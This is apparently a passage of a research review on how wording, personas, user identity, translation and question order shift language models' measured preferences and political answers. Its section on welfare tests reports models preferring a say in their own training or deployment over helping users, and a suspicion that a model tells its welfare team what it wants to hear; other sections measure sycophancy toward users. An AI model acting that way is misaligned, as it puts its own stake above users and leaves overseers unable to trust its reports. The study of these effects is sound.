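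These answers are consistent with models assuming a left-leaning asker, but they have other explanations. A model may predict that the asker wants whichever answer the model treats as correct. Models also gave the expected answer and their own answer in the same reply, so each could have influenced the other. When models rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint of 4.

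The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models accommodate an asker who states a political identity, but much weaker evidence that accommodation causes the left lean when the asker doesn't state one.

### Who asks Claude about its welfare?

Anthropic tests Claude's preferences partly because they might matter to its welfare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published in April, describes two tests that varied how the researchers asked about the model's preferences.

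In one experiment, the model saw pairs from a list of 3,600 tasks and had to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic turned the choices into Elo ratings, the kind of score used to rank chess players. It then repeated the test with a casual wording that did not require the model to do the task, with a note that other AI agents would handle the leftover tasks, and with questions about which task seemed most enjoyable, engaging or helpful. Excluding the helpfulness ranking, the correlations between the rankings were between 0.73 and 0.89. The helpfulness ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the preference ranking. People can also prefer one task and consider another more helpful, so this lower correlation is not necessarily a sign of instability.

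The list included harmful tasks, such as sabotage and harassment. All the Claude models in the test ranked these near the bottom, which raises the correlations. Eleos AI Research, which assessed two earlier versions of the model for Anthropic, found that among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

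In the other test, models chose between a change to their own circumstances, such as a say in their training, and helping a user once. Anthropic asked the question plainly, then with an introduction from its model welfare team, and then with a note that training may cause models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often three models chose the change over a small benefit to a user, such as saving them several hours of work.

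| Model | Plain question | Welfare team asks | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

One passage in the card swaps the last two figures for Mythos Preview. The table uses the order from another passage, which fits the pattern in the other models. Whichever passage is correct, mentioning the welfare team raised the share by at least 24 points. By contrast, when Anthropic asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, only 8% of Mythos Preview's answers differed from its most common one. The three models ranked in the same order under every framing, so their ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

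Anthropic also had interviewers try to lead models towards positive or negative views of their situation. They swayed Mythos Preview somewhat, but it usually kept its core position, and newer models were harder to sway than older ones.

Later in 2026, Anthropic repeated the comparison on Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. When the prompt mentioned Anthropic, the model's two highest-ranked changes were a say in its training and a say in how its successors are deployed. Without that mention, they ranked ninth and twelfth. The ability to end conversations, continued deployment and better memory ranked low in both cases.

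According to Anthropic, when the prompt did not name the company, the model considered the two changes speculative and doubted that its choice would matter. The model's written reasoning supports this. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may instead be saying what the welfare team wants to hear, a concern he also raised about the previous model in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*. Researchers could test the two explanations by having an outside organisation ask the question and state that it has the power to make the changes. Anthropic's explanation would gain support if the two changes returned to the top of the list, while Mowshowitz's would be more likely if they stayed near ninth and twelfth place.

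New information can also explain some shifts. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz reports that this model put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41%, but at 15% to 35% after reading internal documents and a draft of its own system card. The model may have inferred from the documents what Anthropic wanted to hear, but they also contained information about it, which is a legitimate reason to revise an estimate.

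## How much do personas matter, and why do studies give opposite answers?

A persona changes who is supposed to be answering, while changing the task or the asker still leaves the model answering as itself. In the library example, the football coach persona reversed the model's choice, and in *Utility Engineering* a single line naming a politician changed the utilities substantially. It is harder to say how much personas matter in general. Two 2026 studies each gave political questionnaires to seven models. Differences between models accounted for over 90% of the variance in scores in one study and under 3% in the other.

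### The share of variance a factor explains

Both studies report η² (eta squared), the share of the total variance that one factor explains. When every combination of conditions has the same number of scores,

η² = variance of the average scores at each level of the factor / variance of all the scores

The eight cells of the library table average 55%, with a variance of 675 squared percentage points. The library's share averages 80% without a persona and 30% with the coach. Both are 25 points from the overall average, so their variance is 25² = 625, and η² for persona is 625/675 = 92.6%. The templates average 60% and 50%, which gives 25/675 = 3.7%. Language accounts for 0%, and its interaction with persona accounts for the remaining 3.7%.

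Suppose the researcher had picked a nurse instead of the coach, and the nurse's answers favoured the library by 40 points more than the coach's in every cell. The two persona averages would then be 80% and 70%, and the total variance would be only 75. Persona would explain a third of that variance, and the templates' share would rise from 3.7% to a third even though their effect had not changed.

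Unlike a variance component, η² describes only the personas or templates in the study, and it includes some chance variation.

### Ten wordings and twelve personas

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave seven models three political questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test. Each model completed each questionnaire ten times, and only one line of the instructions changed, for example from "What is your opinion on the following proposition" to "State your opinion on the following proposition". The prompts assigned no persona.

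Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, kept the wording fixed and varied the persona. They wrote 12 personas covering four political positions (economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each in three strengths from moderate to extreme. Each description was 70 to 250 words long and used phrases such as "You believe". They put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Seven models answered 70 statements ten times with each persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers.

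| What varied | Share explained by that condition | Share explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings of one line | Under 2% | 90–98% |
| Twelve personas and no persona | 88% (economic), 93% (society) | 2.5% (economic), 0.7% (society) |

The first row covers the five scales in Sakhawat and colleagues' main results. On another scale, which measures attitudes to authority, the model's share was 73%.

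The shares of variance attributed to wording are about as large as chance would produce. With seven models, ten wordings and one run of each combination, the analysis would attribute about a seventh of the variance not explained by model to wording, even if wording had no effect. On the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, differences between models left 3.1% of the variance unexplained, so wording's share would be about 0.44% by chance. Its actual share was 0.53%. The ten wordings therefore made little or no difference, but they were also very similar. Debevc and colleagues made larger changes and found that language, instruction phrasing and answer format each added statistically significant variance for most models.

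Much of the variance between models on that economic scale came from Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored +3.0 while the other six scored between −6.3 and −2.5. Leaving Grok out would reduce the variance between models by about four-fifths. But the models' share of the variance would still be about 96%, judging from the published averages and standard deviations, because the wordings changed the scores very little.

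### Why both results can be right

Bućan and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each study varied, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the variance between models is 1. If a study adds paraphrases that contribute a variance of 0.1, the models' share is 1/1.1 = 91%. If it adds extreme personas that contribute 10, their share falls to 1/11 = 9%, even though the models differ from one another by the same amount. An η² therefore depends on the conditions the researcher sampled as well as on the models.

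The researchers acknowledge that the personas' share is high partly because they designed the personas to span the political range. They argue that this design does not explain the models' small share, since a model whose answers resisted the personas would have increased it. This is only partly right, because the personas push answers in opposite directions. A model whose answers never moved could have almost the same average as one whose answers moved far both left and right. A model's resistance to the personas would appear mainly in the interaction between model and persona.

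The interaction between model and persona was 8% on the economic scale and 5% on the society scale. The models therefore differed more in how they responded to personas than in their average positions, but all of them responded substantially. On a map with both scales running from 0 to 100, personas moved the models an average distance from their no-persona positions that ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 33 for Kimi K2.

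How far a persona moves a model also depends on where the model starts. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by an average of 52 points, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart. Six of the seven models started on the economic left and had further to move right, so the larger shift does not necessarily mean that models follow right-wing instructions more readily. The models stopped 11 points short of the end of the scale with the right-wing persona and 8 points short with the left-wing one. A stronger persona also did not always have a stronger effect. Five models gave less left-wing economic answers with the most radical left-wing persona than with the middle version.

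### Which personas represent actual use?

Twelve political characters do not represent how people use language models. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and Lee (2024) tested models without personas because assigned characters can introduce artificial framing and users typically do not ask for ideological role-play.

How often a persona occurs matters as well as how strong it is. Suppose again that the variance between models is 1 and that extreme personas add a variance of 10 when every conversation has one. If the personas push equally in both directions and only one conversation in ten has one, they add about 1, and the models' share is 50%. If one conversation in a hundred has one, they add 0.1 and the models' share is 91%, the same as with the paraphrases.

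Bućan and colleagues argue that instructions matter in deployment because platforms set system prompts, and software can build a profile of the user from earlier conversations. Most such instructions are probably much milder than the extreme personas in their study. They also gave DeepSeek V3.1 a politically neutral persona, "The Reflective Inquirer", which was about as long as the extreme ones. It moved the model's scores by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four extreme personas. Variance grows with the square of the shift, so personas like this one would contribute only about a ninetieth as much variance as the extreme ones. Some of the 4 points may also be due to chance.

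A more representative study would take its personas from real system prompts and user profiles and weight each kind by how often it occurs. Researchers outside AI companies rarely know those frequencies, but they can report results separately for no persona, everyday roles and extreme characters, so that readers can apply their own weights. Extreme characters are still useful for testing how far an instruction can shift a model's preferences.

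### The model's persona and the user's views

The persona a model adopts and the person it is talking to can both affect its answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues varied the two separately. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both sides of a political question. In one, stricter air-quality rules increased investment in renewable energy but raised manufacturers' costs. The models commented on each item in up to 200 words, and three judge models scored the comments from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

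In the main test of personas, five models played a member of a left-wing, centrist or right-wing group of American voters. Some prompts also described the user as a member of one of these groups, included an opinion from the user, or did both.

| Factor | Share of variance in the scores, across five models |
|---|---|
| Model's persona | 11.2–24.9% |
| User's identity | 4.2–14.5% |
| User's opinion | 4.5–6.9% |
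| Each interaction | 0.1–4.2% |
| Residual | 58.2–66.4% |

The persona's share of the variance is far below the 88% to 93% in the questionnaire study, partly because Fu and colleagues analysed individual comments. Different news items lead to different answers, and this variation stays in the residual, whereas most of it averages out in a total score from 70 statements. The persona accounts for 29% to 64% of the variance outside the residual. The personas were also milder, and the models could write a balanced comment instead of having to pick an answer.

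Because the interactions are small, the effects of the persona and the user roughly add up. Fu and colleagues also measured how far the user's identity and opinion moved each model from the position it took with the same persona but no information about the user. The persona explained at most 1.3% of the variance in the size of these shifts. A persona can therefore set a model's position without making it much harder for a user to move, so it offers little protection against sycophancy. The result is less clear for OpenAI's o4-mini, where the interaction between persona and user identity explained 4.2% of the variance in the scores, nearly a third as much as user identity alone.

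The user's identity and opinion also need separate tests. Among 13 models without personas, those that shifted most in response to the user's identity tended to shift least in response to an opinion (rank correlation −0.76). For example, Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the views it associated with the user's group but away from the user's stated opinions. The exact sizes of all these shifts are uncertain because the judges' scores correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings in a check of 100 comments.

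### A name, a statement or a conversation

A prompt can convey the same persona in several ways. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. Its personas described the user's age, gender or ethnicity, not a character for the model to play. Four of the cues were a name or a direct statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, which came from either a real person or a language model. Seven models answered 1,666 questions, most of which asked for advice or for judgments of fact or blame rather than for preferences.

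Results under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 but led to different conclusions. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and user characteristic for significant differences between groups. They found differences in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a real person's conversation, and in 20 when the user's message stated the characteristic directly. On two tasks, the direction of the difference between Black and White users also tended to reverse between conversations and direct statements.

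The high correlations hide these differences because most of the variation is between questions. Salary recommendations under different cues correlated above 0.98, yet directly stating an older age raised the recommended salary by up to $5,000.

A direct statement tells the model the user's age, while a name only suggests it. The model may also treat a direct statement as a request to take the characteristic into account. A conversation's topic and style may also have their own effects. Weeber and colleagues consider real conversations the most realistic cue, but they recommend testing several cues. The same advice makes sense for a persona that the model adopts, since a researcher can name a football coach, describe one, or list a coach's opinions.

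### Do persona effects carry over to other tasks?

Weeber and colleagues found effects that varied by task. Each task had 18 combinations of cue and characteristic. Groups of users received significantly different results in 11 combinations when models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, but in only three when models answered political questions. A persona effect on one task is therefore weak evidence that the persona will matter on another.

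In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They varied 57 persona attributes, such as risk tolerance, one at a time and measured how much each change shifted the log-odds of answering "A" to questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments.

They measured persona effects in each model before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions, then divided the effect after training by the effect before it and called the result the gain. If high risk tolerance adds 0.5 to the log-odds before training and 1.0 afterwards, the gain is 2. In OLMo-3, training strengthened most persona effects but weakened those of gender on all three kinds of question.

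The researchers then estimated the gains from 181 questions and used them to predict the effects on 45 new questions of the same kinds. In two of the seven models, a separate gain for each attribute and kind of question predicted the effects significantly better than one gain for everything. The improvement was modest, at 3.1% of the total squared size of the effects in OLMo-3 and 1.3% in Qwen2.5. How training changes a persona's effect can thus depend on both the attribute and the kind of question, consistently enough to help predict effects on new questions.

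These patterns carried over less well to other models and wordings. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted the overall size of one model's gains and applied them to another model, the predictions were worse than with a single gain in 40 of 42 cases. After they reworded the prompt, new gains predicted better than the old ones in all six models. Changing only the examples in the prompt or the country it mentioned often did less harm. The gains before and after rewording had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the average gain. A persona effect therefore needs to be measured again when the wording changes.

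Even a model's position without a persona may not predict its behaviour on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their rating errors. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with 26 models a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.39 to be significant, and the reference ratings described whole outlets rather than individual articles.

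### Is an answer in character a preference?

If a researcher tells a model to be a revolutionary socialist and it calls for collective ownership, it is following an instruction. Someone who wants to know the model's own preferences could reasonably ignore the answer. The questionnaire study instructed models to adopt personas with beliefs closely related to those it measured, so the 88% and 93% partly measure how well models apply a description.

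Other results from that study fit this interpretation. With the most extreme personas, models from seven developers changed their answers to many of the same questions, and the average rank correlation between two models' changes was 0.66 to 0.81. The models may share knowledge of what such a person would say, although Bućan and colleagues note that similar training could also explain this. Without a persona, 38% of all answers were neutral, compared with 2% for the most extreme left-wing persona. Qwen3.6 Max gave neutral answers 82% of the time without a persona, so for most statements it had expressed no preference for a persona to override.

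The main reply is that models in use nearly always have some role, even when a test gives them no persona. A chat model with no further instructions still answers as the assistant its developer trained it to be. Sakhawat and colleagues' prompts without a persona still told the model that it was answering a political attitude survey for academic research. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a university researcher, the share of answers closer to Democrats' changed by no more than five percentage points in any model. This fits their finding that models usually assume the asker is a researcher anyway, though the introduction may also have been too bland to have an effect.

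An answer given in character is not necessarily a preference, because some roles determine the answer. A revolutionary socialist has to favour collective ownership, and a football coach has an obvious reason to favour a pitch. An airline's customer service agent has no particular reason to prefer either a pitch or a library. If that role changed the model's choice, obedience to the instruction would be a much weaker explanation. Everyday roles like this one are also closer to actual use than political characters are. A choice that stayed the same across many of them would be a candidate for the preference core, which researchers also look for in internal representations that different personas share.

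## Can the effect of language be isolated?

A persona is usually an explicit instruction, but translating a question can also change who seems to be speaking. A question in Hindi suggests an Indian user even if it never mentions India. Translation can change five things at once:

- the meaning, if the translation is inaccurate
- the tone, such as how polite the question sounds
- the country and kind of person that the question seems to come from
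- the language in which the model reasons
- the language in which it answers

The utilities in *Utility Engineering* correlated highly across seven languages, but a study that finds a difference between languages needs extra conditions to identify the cause. Researchers have mostly used designs with these conditions to measure moral verdicts, advice or beliefs about society, not preferences. Preference studies can use the same designs, but the effects may differ in size.

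### Language and country

A crossed (factorial) design can separate the effect of language from that of country. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. The prompts were in English or the user's own language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two judge models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Comparing English and native-language prompts that both name the country shows what effect language has beyond indicating where the user is from.

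Using the native language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice towards collectivism by 0.144 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice towards individualism by 0.139 points. GPT-5.4's advice moved towards individualism by 0.094 points, but this shift was not statistically significant.

Suppose a researcher analyses only Claude and Gemini and fits one language effect for both. Her estimate is (−0.144 + 0.139)/2 = −0.0025, so she concludes that language makes no difference. Adding dilemmas would only make that estimate more precise. If she adds a model × language interaction, each model gets its own departure from the average, −0.1415 for Claude and +0.1415 for Gemini. The average effect is still almost zero, but she can see that language moves the two models' advice by about 0.14 points each, in opposite directions. With many models, she can treat these departures as random effects and estimate their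 variance.

Neither shift would remain significant after a strict correction for testing three models. But the gap between Claude and Gemini is 0.283 points, which is about three standard errors, judging from the published p-values. The evidence that the two models respond differently is stronger than the evidence for either shift alone.

Other studies also cross nationality with language. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) combines prompts in English or Chinese with a Chinese persona, an American persona or no persona. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) crosses four societies with four survey languages.

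Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option. JEV never generates text, so any effect of language must come from the prompt. It answered 24 questions about cultural values as matched Saudi and American personas. In English, the gap between the personas was 87% of the published difference between the two countries, measured along the direction of that difference. In Arabic, it was 62%. Mixed-language prompts linked the smaller gap in Arabic mainly to the language of the questions, not that of the persona description.

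Prompting JEV in Arabic without a persona did not make it answer like a Saudi persona. On a scale from 0 (its answers with American personas) to 1 (its answers with Saudi personas), its answers without a persona scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. So a prompt's language and the nationality it seems to imply can have quite different effects, at least in this model.

### The language of the story and the language of reasoning

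Many models reason in writing before they answer. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the language of a moral dilemma separately from the language of the model's reasoning. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. They translated the Reddit dilemmas into Chinese and the others into English, then asked models whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language.

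In one dilemma, a forum administrator deleted every controversial thread. When the story and reasoning were in English, the verdict was that this was wrong because it amounted to censorship, but when both were in Chinese, the administrator was judged to have acted reasonably to keep order.

The table shows two measures of each language's effect, averaged over the nine models. The first is how much a model's overall share of "wrong" verdicts changed, in either direction. The second is the flip rate, the share of individual verdicts that changed.

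| Dilemmas | Language changed | Shift in share of "wrong" verdicts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Story | 3.5 points | 18% |
| Reddit | Reasoning | 7.2 points | 18% |
| Chinese | Story | 3.3 points | 16% |
| Chinese | Reasoning | 6.9 points | 13% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the first measure that reasoning language matters about twice as much as story language. The flip rates do not support this, because changing the story's language altered at least as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. The main difference is that changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts more consistently in one direction. In a mixed-effects regression, Chinese reasoning lowered the share of "wrong" verdicts by about 3.5 percentage points on the Reddit dilemmas and 5.4 on the Chinese ones, while story language had no significant effect on either set. The paper calls this regression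 logistic, but the coefficients fit its other results only if they are changes in probability.

According to Li and colleagues, the effect of story language averaged out because some models became harsher with Chinese stories and others more lenient. But the results for individual models show that much of the cancellation also happened within each model. On the Chinese dilemmas with English reasoning, changing the story's language moved no model's share of "wrong" verdicts by more than 2.6 points, yet flip rates ranged from 12% to 22%. A model × language term cannot detect these flips because each model's average barely moves, so the analysis also needs an interaction between language and dilemma. In a preference study, the equivalent is the interaction between language and option, which changes the ranking of the options.

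Some of the flips are probably noise. The researchers ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so they could not measure how many verdicts would change on a repeat run. Noise is a less likely explanation for the shift towards leniency, because eight of the nine models became more lenient on the Chinese dilemmas when they reasoned in Chinese, and only Nemotron became harsher.

The size of the shift is less certain because the reported averages do not match the rates listed for each model. Those rates imply average shifts of 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for story language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both the reported and the implied averages.

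It is also unclear whether the language of reasoning was the cause. The prompt used to make a model reason in Chinese also changed its persona and the language of its answer, because it described the model as a native Chinese speaker and required all output to be in Chinese. Li and colleagues tried to rule out role-play by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. This reduced the number of flips by 12% to 33%, but with only 30 stories, that is a difference of one to four verdicts per model.

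Three of the nine models also often failed to follow the instruction to reason in English when the story was in Chinese. In the other six, the average shift was 5.2 points when the reasoning language changed and 3.5 when the story language changed. The difference between these shifts is much smaller than in the full group.

### Native-language answers and native-speaker personas

A researcher who wants to know how a model would respond in Korean might ask in English and tell the model that it is a native Korean speaker. Won and Hu (August 2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this gives the same results. They put 600 questions from an English-language advice forum to eight models, using 12 other languages.

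They mainly measured the style of the advice, not preferences. For example, a language model rated the advice for social attunement, or attention to other people's feelings and relationships. In a separate test, models had to recommend confrontation, disengagement or redirection (a less direct approach, such as mediation). This is closer to a preference test, but the model was still choosing what would be best for someone else. Two extra conditions help to show which step causes a change.

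| Condition | Confrontation recommended | Social attunement relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| English question and answer | 34.1% | 0 |
| Question translated and then translated back, English answer | 35.4% | −0.07 |
| Translated question, English answer | 30.1% | −0.12 |
| Translated question, answer in the same language | 28.8% | −0.38 |
| English question and answer, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | −0.59 |

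Most of the fall in confrontation appeared as soon as the question was in another language. Translating the question and then translating it back did not lower confrontation, so meaning lost in translation is an unlikely explanation. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the answer's language, because the final instruction and the three labels were in English in every condition.

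Social attunement fell much further when the model also wrote its advice in the other language. Translation could explain part of this drop, because the models translated these answers into English before the rating.

The persona did not reproduce either result. It lowered confrontation by a third as much as native-language answering did, but it lowered social attunement by more. These figures are averages, and the models differed. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended confrontation 19% of the time in the native-language condition and 30% with the persona, while the rates for Gemma 4 31B were 46% and 45%. Won and Hu did not compare the answers with those of real speakers, so readers cannot tell from their results which method represents those speakers better.

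### Gender patterns in five languages

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, September 2026) compared the effect of language with that of the kind of question. It covered eight models, 22 jobs and household tasks, five languages and four countries. In the direct version, models said whether men or women usually do a task in a given country. In the indirect version, they wrote a text such as a film script about a person doing the task, and the researchers recorded the main character's gender. Scores ran from −2 (male) to +2 (female).

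Indirect questions produced scores 0.64 points closer to the male end of the scale. Kazemi and colleagues report that this difference is larger than the variation across models, across countries or across languages.

| Factor | Number of groups | Standard deviation of group averages | Range of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or indirect question | 2 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Model | 8 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
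| Country | 4 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Language | 5 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Task | 22 | 0.67 | 2.03 |

The paper calls these figures variance components, but they are the spread of raw group averages. A true variance component would exclude noise and the effects of the other factors. The paper also compares the range between the two question-type averages (0.64) with the standard deviations for the other factors. For a fair comparison, the table adds the standard deviation for question type, which is 0.45. By that measure, question type mattered more than model or country and about as much as language.

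The figure for country is mostly an effect of language. The researchers used each local language only with its own country, so Hindi prompts were always about India. With English prompts, the average scores for the four countries were within 0.05 points of each other. India's overall average is low because the Hindi prompts averaged −1.15. A fully crossed design would also have asked about Kenya in Hindi and India in Swahili.

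The shift towards men was 1.36 points in Hindi, compared with 0.23 when models answered about India in English. In Yoruba it was 1.27, compared with 0.30 for Nigeria in English. Language therefore seems to interact strongly with question type, but the direct questions were only partly translated. Their instructions and answer choices stayed in English, while the script prompts were entirely in the local language. Answering a direct question and writing a script are also different tasks, since someone who knows that most cooks in a country are women could still write a film about a male cook.

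### Checking that a translation asks the same question

Native speakers translated the prompts in the gender study, but some of the translations changed the question. The Yoruba version of one item confused "cook" with "police officer". A Hindi example in the paper uses a word for "person" that takes masculine verb forms, so a prompt meant to leave the character's gender open contains a masculine verb. This may have contributed to the large shift in Hindi, but it cannot fully explain the pattern across languages, because Yoruba has no grammatical gender and shifted almost as much. The Hausa example asks for a story about several Nigerian doctors, while the English asks for a story about one person. Stories without exactly one main character scored zero, which could have pulled the Hausa results towards neutral.

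Researchers often check a translation by back-translation, which means translating it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original. Won and Hu automated this check. They generated 32 candidate translations of each question, translated each one back four times, and used a program to measure how similar the results were to the original in meaning. They then took the five candidates with the highest average similarity and picked the one whose back-translations varied least. The average similarity was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is identical, ranging from 0.88 for Japanese to 0.98 for Spanish.

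They then repeated the analysis using only translations that scored at least 0.95. This kept 56% of all translations but only 23% of the Japanese ones. In each of the 12 languages, the differences in confrontation and redirection between personas and native-language answering kept the same direction as before, so poor translations that this check can detect do not explain the main result.

Back-translation cannot detect a difference between two translations if the difference disappears in the original language. One question was how to ask your parents to respect your privacy. The procedure chose a blunt, impersonal Korean version over one with the polite forms Koreans normally use when talking about their parents. English does not mark this difference, so both versions came back as nearly the same sentence, with scores of 0.978 and 0.974. In a study of interpersonal advice, however, the level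 of politeness could affect the answer.

A good translation can also get a low score. Li and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.43 between "frenemy" and the Chinese slang term "plastic sister", which has a similar meaning. Some of their translations also adapted the setting, such as by replacing YouTube with the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. This makes the story sound more natural but changes the implied country along with the language. When they repeated the Reddit experiment with translations from Google Translate, the average shifts were 7.8 points for reasoning and 3.4 for story, close to the original result, so the main finding does not seem to depend on one translator.

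With only one translation per language, a researcher cannot separate the effect of Spanish from the effect of a particular Spanish wording. Using several independent translations in each language would be a more thorough test. In the library example, the model without a persona chose the library 90% of the time in English and 80% in Spanish under the first template. If two more Spanish translations gave 89% and 91%, the first translation would be the likely cause of the drop. If they gave 79% and 81%, the more likely cause would be something all the Spanish versions share, such as the language itself or the country it suggests.

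## How do earlier questions and answers change later ones?

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans, in separate questions, whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. When asked about Clinton, 50% said yes if his question came first and 57% if it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second.

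*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) describes three other Gallup polls in which question order had different effects. It widened the gap between answers about the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, raised the answers to both questions about racial hostility, and lowered the answers to both questions about baseball players. Because the effects differ, no single correction would fix all four polls.

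### Separating the question from the answer

An earlier question can suggest a comparison, the model's own earlier answer can make the next one more or less similar to it, and unrelated text can shift answers, which psychologists call priming. A poll of people mixes these effects together because a researcher cannot remove a question from someone's memory. A language model retains nothing between calls except the text that the software sends again, so a researcher can separate the effects by deleting an earlier question, changing the answer to it, or replacing the question with something unrelated.

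Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the town should fund a library and, as a separate yes-or-no question, whether it should fund a football pitch. In a new conversation, the model says yes to the library 80% of the time and yes to the pitch 60% of the time. When the pitch question comes second, the model says yes to it 68% of the time after a yes to the library and 48% after a no. The overall share for the pitch is then

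0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 48% = 64%

Asking about the library first raised support for the pitch by 4 points, but support differed by 20 points depending on how the model answered the library question. If support had been 75% after either answer, the order effect would have been 15 points and the model's answer would have made no difference. Comparing the two orders doesn't show whether the model's answer matters, so the researcher also has to compare support after each answer.

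### The pull of the model's own answers

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured this pull in 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Pairing each subject's questions in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. For each pair, Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured the probabilities of its answers to the second. The two versions of each conversation differed by one token.

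The *coupling* of a pair is the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after a "Yes" to the first, minus the log-odds after a "No". In the library example it is ln(68/32) − ln(48/52) = 0.83. A positive coupling means that answering "Yes" to the first question makes a "Yes" to the second more likely than answering "No" does.

Changing the first answer moved the probability of the second by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, a very small Qwen model. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, most couplings were negative, meaning that the second answer moved away from the first. Some negative couplings reflect reasonable inference rather than an arbitrary effect. For example, a model that has called a tomato a fruit has reason to deny that it is a vegetable.

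Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the point for "No" from the point for "Yes" gives a direction in that space. The directions for different questions shared a large component, even across topics. Armstrong removed this component by setting every point's position along it to a fixed average and leaving the other dimensions unchanged. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, whereas removing a random direction left most or all of it.

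The later parts of a model can respond to this direction in opposite ways. Armstrong's main system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. With that prompt, 12% of the pairs had a positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, compared with 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. The logical relations between the questions were the same under both prompts, so inference alone cannot explain the reversal. Armstrong compared the two prompts in six models, and the internal mechanism reversed only in this one, but this case shows that a persona can change the direction of an order effect.

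Removing the shared direction is a poor way to get answers unaffected by the conversation history. Even the least disruptive version changed two Qwen models' answers to 34% and 40% of questions asked on their own, which suggests that the direction also carries some of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Starting a new conversation is simpler and doesn't have this side effect.

The couplings are also a poor measure of how often a model's answers change in practice, because Armstrong inserted answers that the model might almost never give. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the instruction-tuned models gave at least 99% probability to one answer when they saw the second question alone. If a model would answer "Yes" to the first question 999 times in 1,000, its behaviour after a "No" hardly affects the overall result but counts for half of the coupling.

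### The QQ equality

Researchers have tried to use a regularity in human answers to test how order effects arise. The table shows how people answered the Clinton and Gore questions, including only those who said yes or no to each.

| Order | Yes to both | Yes to Clinton only | Yes to Gore only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 49.0% | 4.5% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| Gore first | 56.3% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 21.3% |

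Order changed the support for both men, but the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions was almost the same, at 22.1% with Clinton first and 22.5% with Gore first. This is the *QQ equality*, short for quantum question equality. With A and B as the two questions and the answers written in the order given, it states that

P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) = P(B yes, A no) + P(B no, A yes)

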